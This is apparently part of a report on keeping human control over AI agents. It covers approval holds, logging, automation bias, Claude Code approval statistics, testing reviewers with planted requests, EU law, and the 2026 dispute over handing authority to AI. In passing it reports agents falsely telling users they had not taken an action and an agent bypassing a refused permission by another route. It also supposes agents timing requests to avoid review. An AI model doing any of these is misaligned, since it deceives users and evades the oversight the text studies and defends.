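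To do this, the company needs a map of which steps depend on which. An agent may choose its steps as it goes, so the map has to include new steps as the agent adds them. If the software cannot tell whether a step depends on the disputed one, it should hold that step too. Similarly, a pause in organ donation stops only the preparations for donation, while the hospital continues to care for the patient.

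Someone also has to enforce the hold. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose putting the checks in separate software that evaluates each of the agent's requests:

Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

Here q is the request, Π is the set of company policies, d is the decision and Γ is the list of obligations attached to it. For example, a request to delete payroll data might require a manager's approval, a notice to the accountant and an entry in the log. Because the check runs outside the model, the agent's reasoning cannot override it. But employees of the company SuperAgentX AI created this design, and it works only as well as the policies written for it.

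### Recording who approved what

HRSA could reconstruct the Kentucky case because the coordinator had written down what she saw at the time. The organisation's summaries would have been much less useful, since it reported drug intoxication as the mechanism of death in 28 of the 351 cases, while its own notes and test results linked 98 cases to active drug use.

A company should therefore keep the evidence behind an approval as well as the approval itself. For the payroll deletion, the record should include:

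- the exact command and the fingerprint of the data it would remove
- the name and role of the person who approved it, and when
- what that person could see, including the rehearsal's results and any warnings
- any objection or pause, and who decided to resume and why
- what the command actually did

The software that carries out the command should write this record, because an agent's own account can be false. In Liu and colleagues' tests, agents sometimes took an action and then told the user they had not.

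*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act already has requirements for logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14). The paper advises companies that provide agents to start with a complete inventory of each agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. That inventory would also help an engineer draw the map of dependent steps. But the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents by early 2026, so companies had to work out for themselves how the rules apply.

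### When nobody answers

If the payroll manager does not respond to a request by the deadline, the software can cancel it, hold it or proceed. Cancelling means the agent has to make a new request based on current information. Holding keeps the request open while the software contacts someone else. Proceeding treats her silence as consent.

Suppose she receives 1,000 requests and would refuse 50 of them if she considered them all. She misses the deadline for 30 percent, whether they are sound or not. If unanswered requests proceed, 15 actions that she would have refused go ahead. If they lapse, 285 sound actions do not happen. Let H be the harm from each wrong action and D the harm from each sound action that never happens. Cancelling is better than proceeding when

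**285D < 15H, or H > 19D**

Holding actions usually causes a smaller loss than cancelling them, because the sound ones are only delayed. If each delay causes a loss of d, holding is better than proceeding when H is more than 19 times d. Storing an old database for another day costs almost nothing, so holding its deletion easily meets this condition.

The calculation probably makes proceeding without an answer look better than it is. People tend to put off difficult requests, so the requests that go unanswered may be mistaken more often than the rest. An agent could also learn to finish more tasks by asking at three in the morning, when its reviewer is unlikely to answer, and so avoid review.

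| Unanswered request | What to do at the deadline | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the old payroll database | Hold | Storage is cheap, and a second person can decide tomorrow |
| Pay this month's wages | Pay the amounts already approved last month and hold any changes | Staff need the money, and payroll can correct a difference later |
| Buy goods at this morning's price | Cancel | The price may have changed |
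| Strike a target with a weapon | Cancel | People may have moved into the area |
| Disconnect a computer during a cyberattack | Proceed under a plan approved beforehand | Waiting may destroy records, and an engineer can reconnect the computer |

A hold also needs a time limit. If nobody has answered by then, the request should go to a second named person. If that person does not answer either, the request should lapse and somebody should find out why. Similarly, if the agreed date for reviewing a time-limited trial of treatment passes without a meeting, doctors should not take that as permission to withdraw the treatment. Whoever answers a request should see the current facts, since an approval given on Monday may rest on what the agent found on Friday.

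### Emergency exceptions

An agent may act without approval if waiting would probably cause grave, permanent harm before anyone could answer. It should still try to reach a person, and take the smallest step that prevents the harm. Doctors treat unconscious patients in an emergency on much the same basis, and can follow with a time-limited trial of treatment once they have time to talk with the family.

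Sometimes the only effective step is irreversible. Suppose a dam is about to overflow at night and might collapse. Opening the gates would flood farmland downstream, but a collapse could destroy a town. People should decide beforehand at what water level the gates open and how to warn the farmers. An agent may then carry out that plan if two separate sensors confirm the level and the operators do not answer. It should not have the power to change the plan or decide for itself that some other situation is an emergency.

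The exception should end as soon as a person takes over. That person should first reverse whatever is still reversible and help anyone the action has harmed. A formal review should follow by a fixed deadline. OPTN's deadline for reporting a pause is a reasonable model. The report is due 72 hours after the pause begins or 24 hours after it is resolved, whichever comes first.

The reviewer should have neither written the emergency plan nor gained from its use. They should judge the action on what the agent could have known at the time, and ask whether a smaller step would have worked. They should also count how often the agent has used the exception. Ten uses in a month probably mean that the company has too few people on call or defines emergencies too loosely. The reviewer also needs the original logs. OPTN first closed the Kentucky case after receiving only a one-page letter from the organisation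 it was investigating.

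## Testing whether the human control is real

Holds, pauses and deadlines protect nobody if the person who reviews an agent's requests approves them all without scrutiny. A company can have a sign-off procedure on paper while its agent decides alone in practice. Such a company lacks meaningful human control, which requires that a human's judgment can change the outcome and that a human can fairly be held responsible for it.

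### From autonomous weapons to a general account

The term comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. Governments broadly support the idea but have never agreed on a definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

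In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define meaningful human control precisely. They began with the problem that a person can be "in the loop" without controlling anything, for example if her whole job is to press a button when a light comes on. They argued that meaningful control requires at least two things, which they called tracking and tracing.

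Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, both in the situations that arise and in those that could easily have arisen. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An agent that deletes every file nobody has opened for a year has the same fault. Most of what it deletes will be rubbish, as its owner wants, but it will also delete the insurance policy the owner needs after a fire.

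Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe well-meaning programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and well-meaning commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This fails the tracing requirement because no one both sees the danger and thinks it is their job to prevent it.

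By this account, approving an action immediately beforehand is not enough for control, as when an employee approves a command she cannot read. Such approval may not always be necessary either. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, want a human to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that commanders can keep control by planning carefully where and how they use the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, but doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. Similarly, dam operators who decide in advance when an agent may open the gates could have meaningful control over it.

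### Six checks on the person who approves

A company needs more specific questions to test a particular approver. Her reasons can affect what happens only if she has the power to refuse, enough information and enough time. Questions about her competence and accountability come from the tracing condition. The question of her independence comes from medicine, where a surrogate who will inherit from the patient may be responding to the wrong reasons.

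The table applies the six checks to two cases. In one, the daughter of Ruth Adler, the invented stroke patient, decides with a doctor whether to stop tube feeding. In the other, Lena works for an online shop and approves an agent's requests to issue refunds, edit customer records and delete closed accounts. She receives forty requests an hour.

| Check | Ruth's daughter and the doctor | Lena |
|---|---|---|
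| Power to refuse: does a "no" stop the action? | Yes, feeding continues unless the daughter agrees | Partly, because the agent may try another way |
| Information: can she see what will happen? | She can visit Ruth and question the doctor about the prognosis | She sees a command, but not which accounts it will delete |
| Time: can she think before answering? | Days or weeks | 90 seconds at most |
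| Competence: can she judge what she sees? | The daughter knows Ruth, and the doctor knows strokes | She knows the customers but cannot read code |
| Independence: can she refuse without losing by it? | The daughter may inherit, so an outside doctor reviews the case | Her bonus depends on how many requests she completes |
| Accountability: can she fairly answer for the result? | Both give reasons that a court could examine | Her name is in the log, but she could not have seen the mistake |

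A company should not average these results. If Lena has ninety seconds, it doesn't matter that she could have understood the request in ten minutes. The bedside case passes more easily in theory than in many hospitals, where families may have to decide within three days, perhaps without anyone having asked who will inherit.

A person's power to refuse is harder to establish with an AI agent than with a ventilator, because an agent may try another way to do what was refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a software practitioner who refused several permission requests and then watched the agent continue by a different approach. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit. So when Lena refuses to let an agent delete an account, the software should also block every other way of deleting it until someone with the authority to lift the block does so.

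Approval requests often don't tell users what they need to know. Problems with user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of the 290 reports of agents misusing files that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Explanations from the AI are not a reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they do not consistently reduce people's deference to medical AI, and sometimes increase their trust in wrong advice. A list of the accounts the command will delete, produced by software the agent does not control, would help Lena more.

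As for time, managers have long asked how many workers one person can supervise, a number they call the span of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly asks how many AI agents an expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many errors. The answer will depend on the task, so Lena's employer would have to test her to find it.

### How sign-off decays

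Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, affects experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The experiment shows how strongly a suggestion can influence radiologists, but not how often they make mistakes in practice, because a real product would probably make fewer errors.

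Training does not fully solve this. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious mistakes inserted. Those given the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse.

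The effort it takes to disagree with the AI also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, found that requiring some participants to correct any AI error they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. If Lena can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse, the form encourages her to approve. The experiment also found that participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

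Some evidence suggests that reviewers do not always defer to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while specialists doing something like their real work showed much weaker bias or none. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US military academy at West Point and members of the general public both rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. This comparison depends partly on how often the advice was correct, but it suggests that some reviewers will block sound actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so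 a company cannot assume that its own reviewers have it or lack it.

#### Permission requests from coding agents

The most direct evidence about agents is that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93 percent, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests altogether.

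A high approval rate could mean that most requests are safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

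Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also not protecting their own projects, and someone whose own database was at risk might look harder. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode would block safe ones. Even so, a 5 percent catch rate late in a session would have to rise a great deal before anyone could rely on it for irreversible actions.

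The testers added little to the automated check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, which brought the total stopped to 943. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. They may simply want something different, so the rejections do not prove that they would notice a danger. But the rejections suggest that users think about a proposal when it is about their goals and they are not asked to review one every minute.

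#### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Human sign-off can become a formality even when the software is simple. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna was using a basic program to flag claims where the treatment was not listed for the diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

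Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, because the patients had already received it. Some patients still had to pay for that care. A congressional committee asked Cigna for information, and patients sued in California, where a federal judge let part of the case continue in March 2025. California has passed a law on who may deny such claims. The doctors were qualified and had the power to refuse, so the arrangement would have passed a check for only those two things.

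### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applied the term to a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology and the company behind it at the person's expense. Elish thought this could happen by accident or by design.

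In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if anything went wrong. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash without recognising her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had done too little to supervise its drivers or keep them alert.

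Vasquez was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that almost never needed help, and people do that job badly. Each party's share of responsibility in such a case should depend on what it could have prevented.

Lena's position is worse. Suppose the agent asks her to approve "clean up closed accounts", but its command also deletes 200 active ones. Her employer can produce a log showing that she approved it. A fair investigator would ask whether an attentive person with the same training and screen, and ninety seconds to decide, could have noticed the problem. If not, the person who designed the approval process should answer for the loss. Promoting someone to take the blame would not help either because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a manager who neither understands the system nor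 can change it does not meet the tracing condition, whatever their position in the organisation.

### Measuring how well a reviewer catches mistakes

Suppose Lena's agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. If she rejects 3 percent at random, she catches an average of 0.3 harmful requests (10 × 0.03) and has about a 74 percent chance (0.97¹⁰) of catching none. The table compares her with three other reviewers.

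| Reviewer | Harmful requests caught (of 10) | Sound requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% |
| Careful but imperfect | 8 | 22 | 97% |
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% |

The careful reviewer and the random one approve equally often, and the perfect reviewer approves more often than either. A manager who took more refusals as a sign of better review would prefer the random reviewer to the perfect one.

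A better measure uses two rates:

**Discrimination = share of harmful requests refused − share of sound requests refused**

The random reviewer scores 3% − 3%, or zero. The careful one scores 80% − 2.2%, or about 78 percentage points. A reviewer who refuses everything also scores zero, so a reviewer cannot improve her score just by being stricter.

To calculate this, the company needs to know which requests are harmful. It can write some harmful requests itself, plant them among the real ones, and count how many the reviewer refuses. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. The planted requests must do nothing if the reviewer approves them. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text on the screen changed.

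A few planted requests give only a rough estimate of how often Lena catches them. If she catches 8 out of 10, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for her true catch rate is about 49 to 94 percent. If she catches 40 out of 50, the interval narrows to about 67 to 89 percent. Even if she catches all 50, she could still be missing up to about 6 percent of such requests.

Planting 50 requests at once would distort the result, because people look harder when they often find something. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for an object missed it 7 percent of the time when half the pictures contained it, and 30 percent of the time when only 1 percent did. If the company plants one request in every 200, it will need 10,000 requests to reach 50, which is about six weeks of full-time work at forty an hour. The company should plant requests both early and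 late in the day. Some should resemble real accidents, such as a request in which the agent describes a live database as a test database, because Lena could catch an obvious disaster without checking carefully.

Another test shows whether a reviewer makes mistakes because she defers to the AI or because she lacks knowledge. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a way to measure automation bias by counting how often wrong advice makes people abandon a correct judgment. Lena could judge a set of planted requests on their facts, then see the agent's recommendation and answer again. If she correctly refuses 50 requests but approves 10 of them after seeing the recommendation, the advice has overturned 20 percent of her correct judgments. Hiding the recommendation until she has answered would help her defer less. If she was wrong before she saw any advice, she needs training or better information.

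The company should also record how long each review takes. A reviewer who spends one second on a request has not read it, but a long review proves little because the reviewer may have been doing something else. The company should repeat all these tests, because reviewers' behaviour can change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back to their old habits.

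### What to do when reviewers miss too much

If Lena catches 5 percent of the planted requests, telling her to concentrate is unlikely to be enough. The most promising change is to send her fewer requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes software that always blocks some dangerous actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and sends only the rest to a person. If 20 of the 1,000 requests reach Lena, she can spend half an hour on each and finish in 10 hours instead of 25.

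This works only if the software sorts the requests correctly, since Lena will never see a harmful request that the software allows. The company should therefore plant harmful requests at the start of the process, to test both the software and Lena. Rules that a user sets in advance have a similar weakness. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission given earlier may not fit a later situation.

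*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that companies rotate reviewers between tasks, flag low-quality approvals, and choose reviewers who have the right expertise and do not benefit from approving requests. It also suggests checking whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires, which could mean that the agent is adapting to weaker oversight. These are mostly proposals, and a company could use planted requests to test which ones help.

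### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

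European data protection authorities say in their guidance that companies can't get around the word "solely" by adding a token human. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in December 2023. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

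Under the ruling, the human's actual influence matters rather than her job title, but the ruling doesn't define "strongly". Planting errors in the scores could provide evidence of that influence. If bank staff refused loans to 95 of 100 applicants whose scores were obviously wrong, it would be hard to argue that the staff were deciding. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so anyone relying on it should check the current text.

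The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* adds that under Article 26(2), organisations using these systems must choose overseers with competence, training and authority.

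These duties cover power to refuse, information and competence fairly well. But Article 14 does not say how much time an overseer needs, and it requires a separate check only through the two-person rule for remote identification. It also does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, since 20 hours of training did not protect the physicians in the ChatGPT trial.

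Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among those uses. The duties for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery start on 2 August 2028. An agent that deletes an ordinary company's files would usually fall outside these categories, even if the damage is permanent.

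### Can oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the supervising that the policies expect of them. He argued that these policies can do harm by giving false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, point to the official who has the last word, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

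Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency goes ahead. The agency would have to show beforehand that a reviewer can succeed, rather than critics having to show that she is failing.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person overseeing an AI may have jobs besides catching errors, such as treating someone with dignity, explaining a decision or slowing the process down. A nurse who tells a family about a decision may be valuable even if she never changes one. But lawmakers should specify which job they want done, because someone who is good at explaining decisions may be no use at stopping bad ones.

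In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to intervene, understands the situation well enough, controls her own behaviour and has suitable intentions. Automation bias also varies enough between settings to suggest that better design can reduce it. Both points answer the claim that people cannot supervise algorithms at all, but a company still has to show that its own reviewers can do so.

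Green's objection is therefore a good reason to require evidence such as catch rates from planted requests, preferably written and published by somebody outside the company. The objection is harder to answer when nobody should be using the system at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals. A reviewer at an insurer might catch every claim that the software wrongly denies under the insurer's rules, even though the rules themselves deny sick people treatment they need. She would get a perfect score on planted requests, because they test only whether she applies the rules.

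## Whether a human must decide even where AI is more accurate

Planted requests might also show that the shop's software catches more harmful requests than Lena does, just as Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers. A company in that position needs a reason to keep a human reviewer. In November 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies argued publicly over a much broader version of this problem.

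### The dispute of November 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Mills quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical" or "safety-critical" cases.

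Amodei had said this in February in a New York Times interview, which Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO* transcribes. The interviewer suggested that a society might one day keep human judges only because its laws required them, which would make staying in charge a choice. Amodei answered that people would often want to stay in charge, even in some cases where they make worse decisions on average, but he made an exception for life-critical cases. He did not say which cases he meant, so the phrase could cover a car's brakes or the withdrawal of a ventilator. He also said that AI should not replace judges. Mills did report that Amodei wanted humans to stay in charge in many cases.

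Other executives were already arguing for human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (Giella, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress" (Free Press Journal, *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future*). His colleague Dean Ball had said in an October lecture at Harvard that much of the industry accepts a handover because people think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good (Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

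Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared. He called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will "absurd" and wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He also called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" (Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Altman had used the same words about a handover to AI earlier that month.

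Amodei has a mixed view of letting AI complete a task by itself, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He wrote that in many cases this "will save a lot of lives", but he would consider limits on how independently AI builds its own successors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by the report he disputed. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, finds Amodei's denial unconvincing, given his earlier writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

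On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies respect it.

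Amodei and Altman say nearly the same thing about whether AI should govern. Some tasks are harder cases than governing. Deciding whether to stop Ruth Adler's tube feeding is a task with a beginning and an end, but whoever decides has more power over her than most governments ever use.

Giving AI one task after another can also add up to letting it govern. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI replaces people in one role after another, that need weakens, and those who resist lose out to competitors who do not. This can happen without anyone deciding to hand over society. This is a prediction, and it depends on AI becoming the cheaper choice in almost every role. But it means that approving each task on its merits would not guarantee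 that people stay in control overall.

### The argument from accuracy

According to Mills, the case for handing life-critical decisions to AI is roughly that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so is irrational or even unethical. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. In some kinds of decision, mistakes kill people.
2. In some of these, AI makes fewer mistakes than people do.
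3. Giving a human the final say therefore leads to more deaths.
4. Nothing else that the human contributes is worth those deaths.
5. So AI should have the final say.

If doctors are wrong in 5 percent of 10,000 decisions and an AI would be wrong in 2 percent, requiring doctors to decide means 300 more mistakes. Anyone who supports that requirement has to explain what justifies the additional mistakes.

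The first premise is true, but counting mistakes can hide how much harm they do. Suppose that wrongly withdrawing treatment is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing it. If 50 of the doctors' 500 mistakes are wrongful withdrawals, their mistakes do 50 × 9 + 450, or 900 units of harm. If 150 of the AI's 200 mistakes are wrongful withdrawals, they do 150 × 9 + 50, or 1,400 units, so the AI does more harm than the doctors even though it is more accurate. A company can correct for this by measuring harm instead of errors, if people agree on how bad each kind of mistake is.

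#### What counts as the right answer

Proponents of letting AI decide where it is more accurate often cite self-driving cars. The example suits their argument unusually well, because nearly everyone on the road wants to avoid a crash and can see afterwards whether one happened. A prognosis is harder to check, because once a patient's treatment stops, nobody learns what would have happened had it continued.

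A decision about treatment is harder still, because it also depends on what the patient would accept. Suppose a model correctly estimates that two stroke patients each have a 30 percent chance of speaking again. One would accept a year of tube feeding for a 10 percent chance, while the other would refuse it for anything less than 50 percent. A system that recommends the same thing for both is wrong about one of them, and better medical data would not correct the error.

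The developers of such a system must choose what to score it against. If they use the decisions of a panel of doctors, 95 percent accuracy means that the system agrees with the panel in 95 percent of cases. If they use what patients wrote when healthy, the system gets credit for matching those statements even when the patients would have changed their minds. The two scores could rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders, so "more accurate than a human" has no clear meaning until someone decides what the answers should match. That decision is a value judgement, and test results cannot settle it.

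If AI learns to predict patients' values, as the designers of preference predictors hope, the second premise would hold for patients who can no longer speak. It would still fail for those who can, because a competent patient who weighs a 30 percent chance and declines the tube is largely determining the right answer for herself rather than predicting it.

### What a human adds to an accurate system

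The third premise is that people make an accurate system worse, which is often true. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but adding people lowered performance when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so cases where adding people lowers performance are probably more common now.

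Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use the model GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying its answers. But people had already examined the patients and chosen which facts to write down, and the experiment did not test whether GPT-4 could do that.

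Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, measured by defendants' misconduct before trial. The other 10 percent did better, apparently because they used information that the algorithm did not have. Misconduct is an incomplete measure, since a judge may also care that a defendant would lose her job if jailed.

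Dividing the work differently can produce better results. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. This method found 29 percent more cancers than having two radiologists read every mammogram, the usual practice, with 44 percent less reading. The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so we cannot tell from it whether the radiologists improved on the software's own decisions.

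The benefit of adding a person may also be temporary. Amodei told the New York Times that for 15 or 20 years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a human checking a computer's moves could defeat any computer playing alone, but that eventually the human no longer improved the computer's play.

#### When a veto is worth having

A little arithmetic shows why a human reviewer becomes harder to justify as AI improves. Let w be the share of an AI's proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer refuses, and f the share of sound proposals that she refuses. She reduces the number of mistakes only if

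**w × c > (1 − w) × f**

Suppose a human reviewer catches half of the AI's wrong proposals. If 10 percent of the proposals are wrong, she can refuse up to 5.6 percent of the sound ones and still do more good than harm. If only 2 percent are wrong, she can refuse only about 1 percent of the sound ones, and few reviewers are that precise.

The result changes if the two mistakes are not equally bad. Let H be the harm when a wrong proposal goes ahead and D the harm when a sound one is refused. The reviewer is then worth having if

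**w × c × H > (1 − w) × f × D**

If 2 percent of proposals are wrong and H is nine times D, she can refuse about 9 percent of the sound ones before her veto does more harm than good. So a person who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the outcome if she can only block permanent actions and blocking them does little harm. This is a good argument for a human veto over deleting a database, but a poor one for letting a tired doctor stop a machine from restarting someone's heart, because wrongly refusing would then be irreversible.

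The evidence therefore supports the third premise for some arrangements but not others, and a company can find out which kind it has by measuring c and f. The following arguments concern the fourth premise and are meant to justify a human decision even where it makes the outcome somewhat worse.

### Somebody has to answer for it

Usman Zafar argues that AI should never have final authority over a decision that can cause irreversible harm, in which he includes death, permanent disability, indefinite loss of liberty and irreparable ecological damage. His reason is that an AI cannot bear responsibility, be punished or take part in "moral repair", which means putting things right with the people one has wronged. A doctor who wrongly stops a patient's feeding can explain herself to the patient's daughter and apologise. She may also lose her licence, and she must live with what she did. Zafar does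 not think this accountability makes human judgement reliable, and he wants structured limits on human decisions as well.

One objection is that people can be held accountable for a machine without making its decisions. When a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer pays compensation, explains the failure and recalls the model, even though none of its employees was driving. Having an accountable decision-maker also does little for a patient who dies of her mistake. Many patients would sensibly choose software with a 2 percent risk of death over a doctor with a 5 percent risk, even though only the doctor would feel remorse.

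This objection defeats the claim that a human must make every such decision. But someone must still answer for the system as a whole, and that person must have understood the risk and been able to refuse it. A manufacturer can answer for its brakes because it can test them against agreed standards before selling them. It is less clear that a hospital director could answer for ten thousand decisions to let patients die, each depending on facts she never saw. If a doctor could not have judged those decisions either, having her sign each one would only give the hospital somebody to blame.

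### Being able to argue with whoever decides

On one view, people whose lives are at stake are owed a decision by someone who can hear their reasons and grasp what the loss would mean, and treating them as cases to process wrongs them even if the answer is correct. Ruth's daughter, for example, may want more than the right result. She can tell a doctor, "You've only seen my mother asleep," and the doctor can come back in the afternoon, watch Ruth smile at her grandson and think again. Amodei seemed to feel some of this when he said that a patient might not want a machine to diagnose her cancer.

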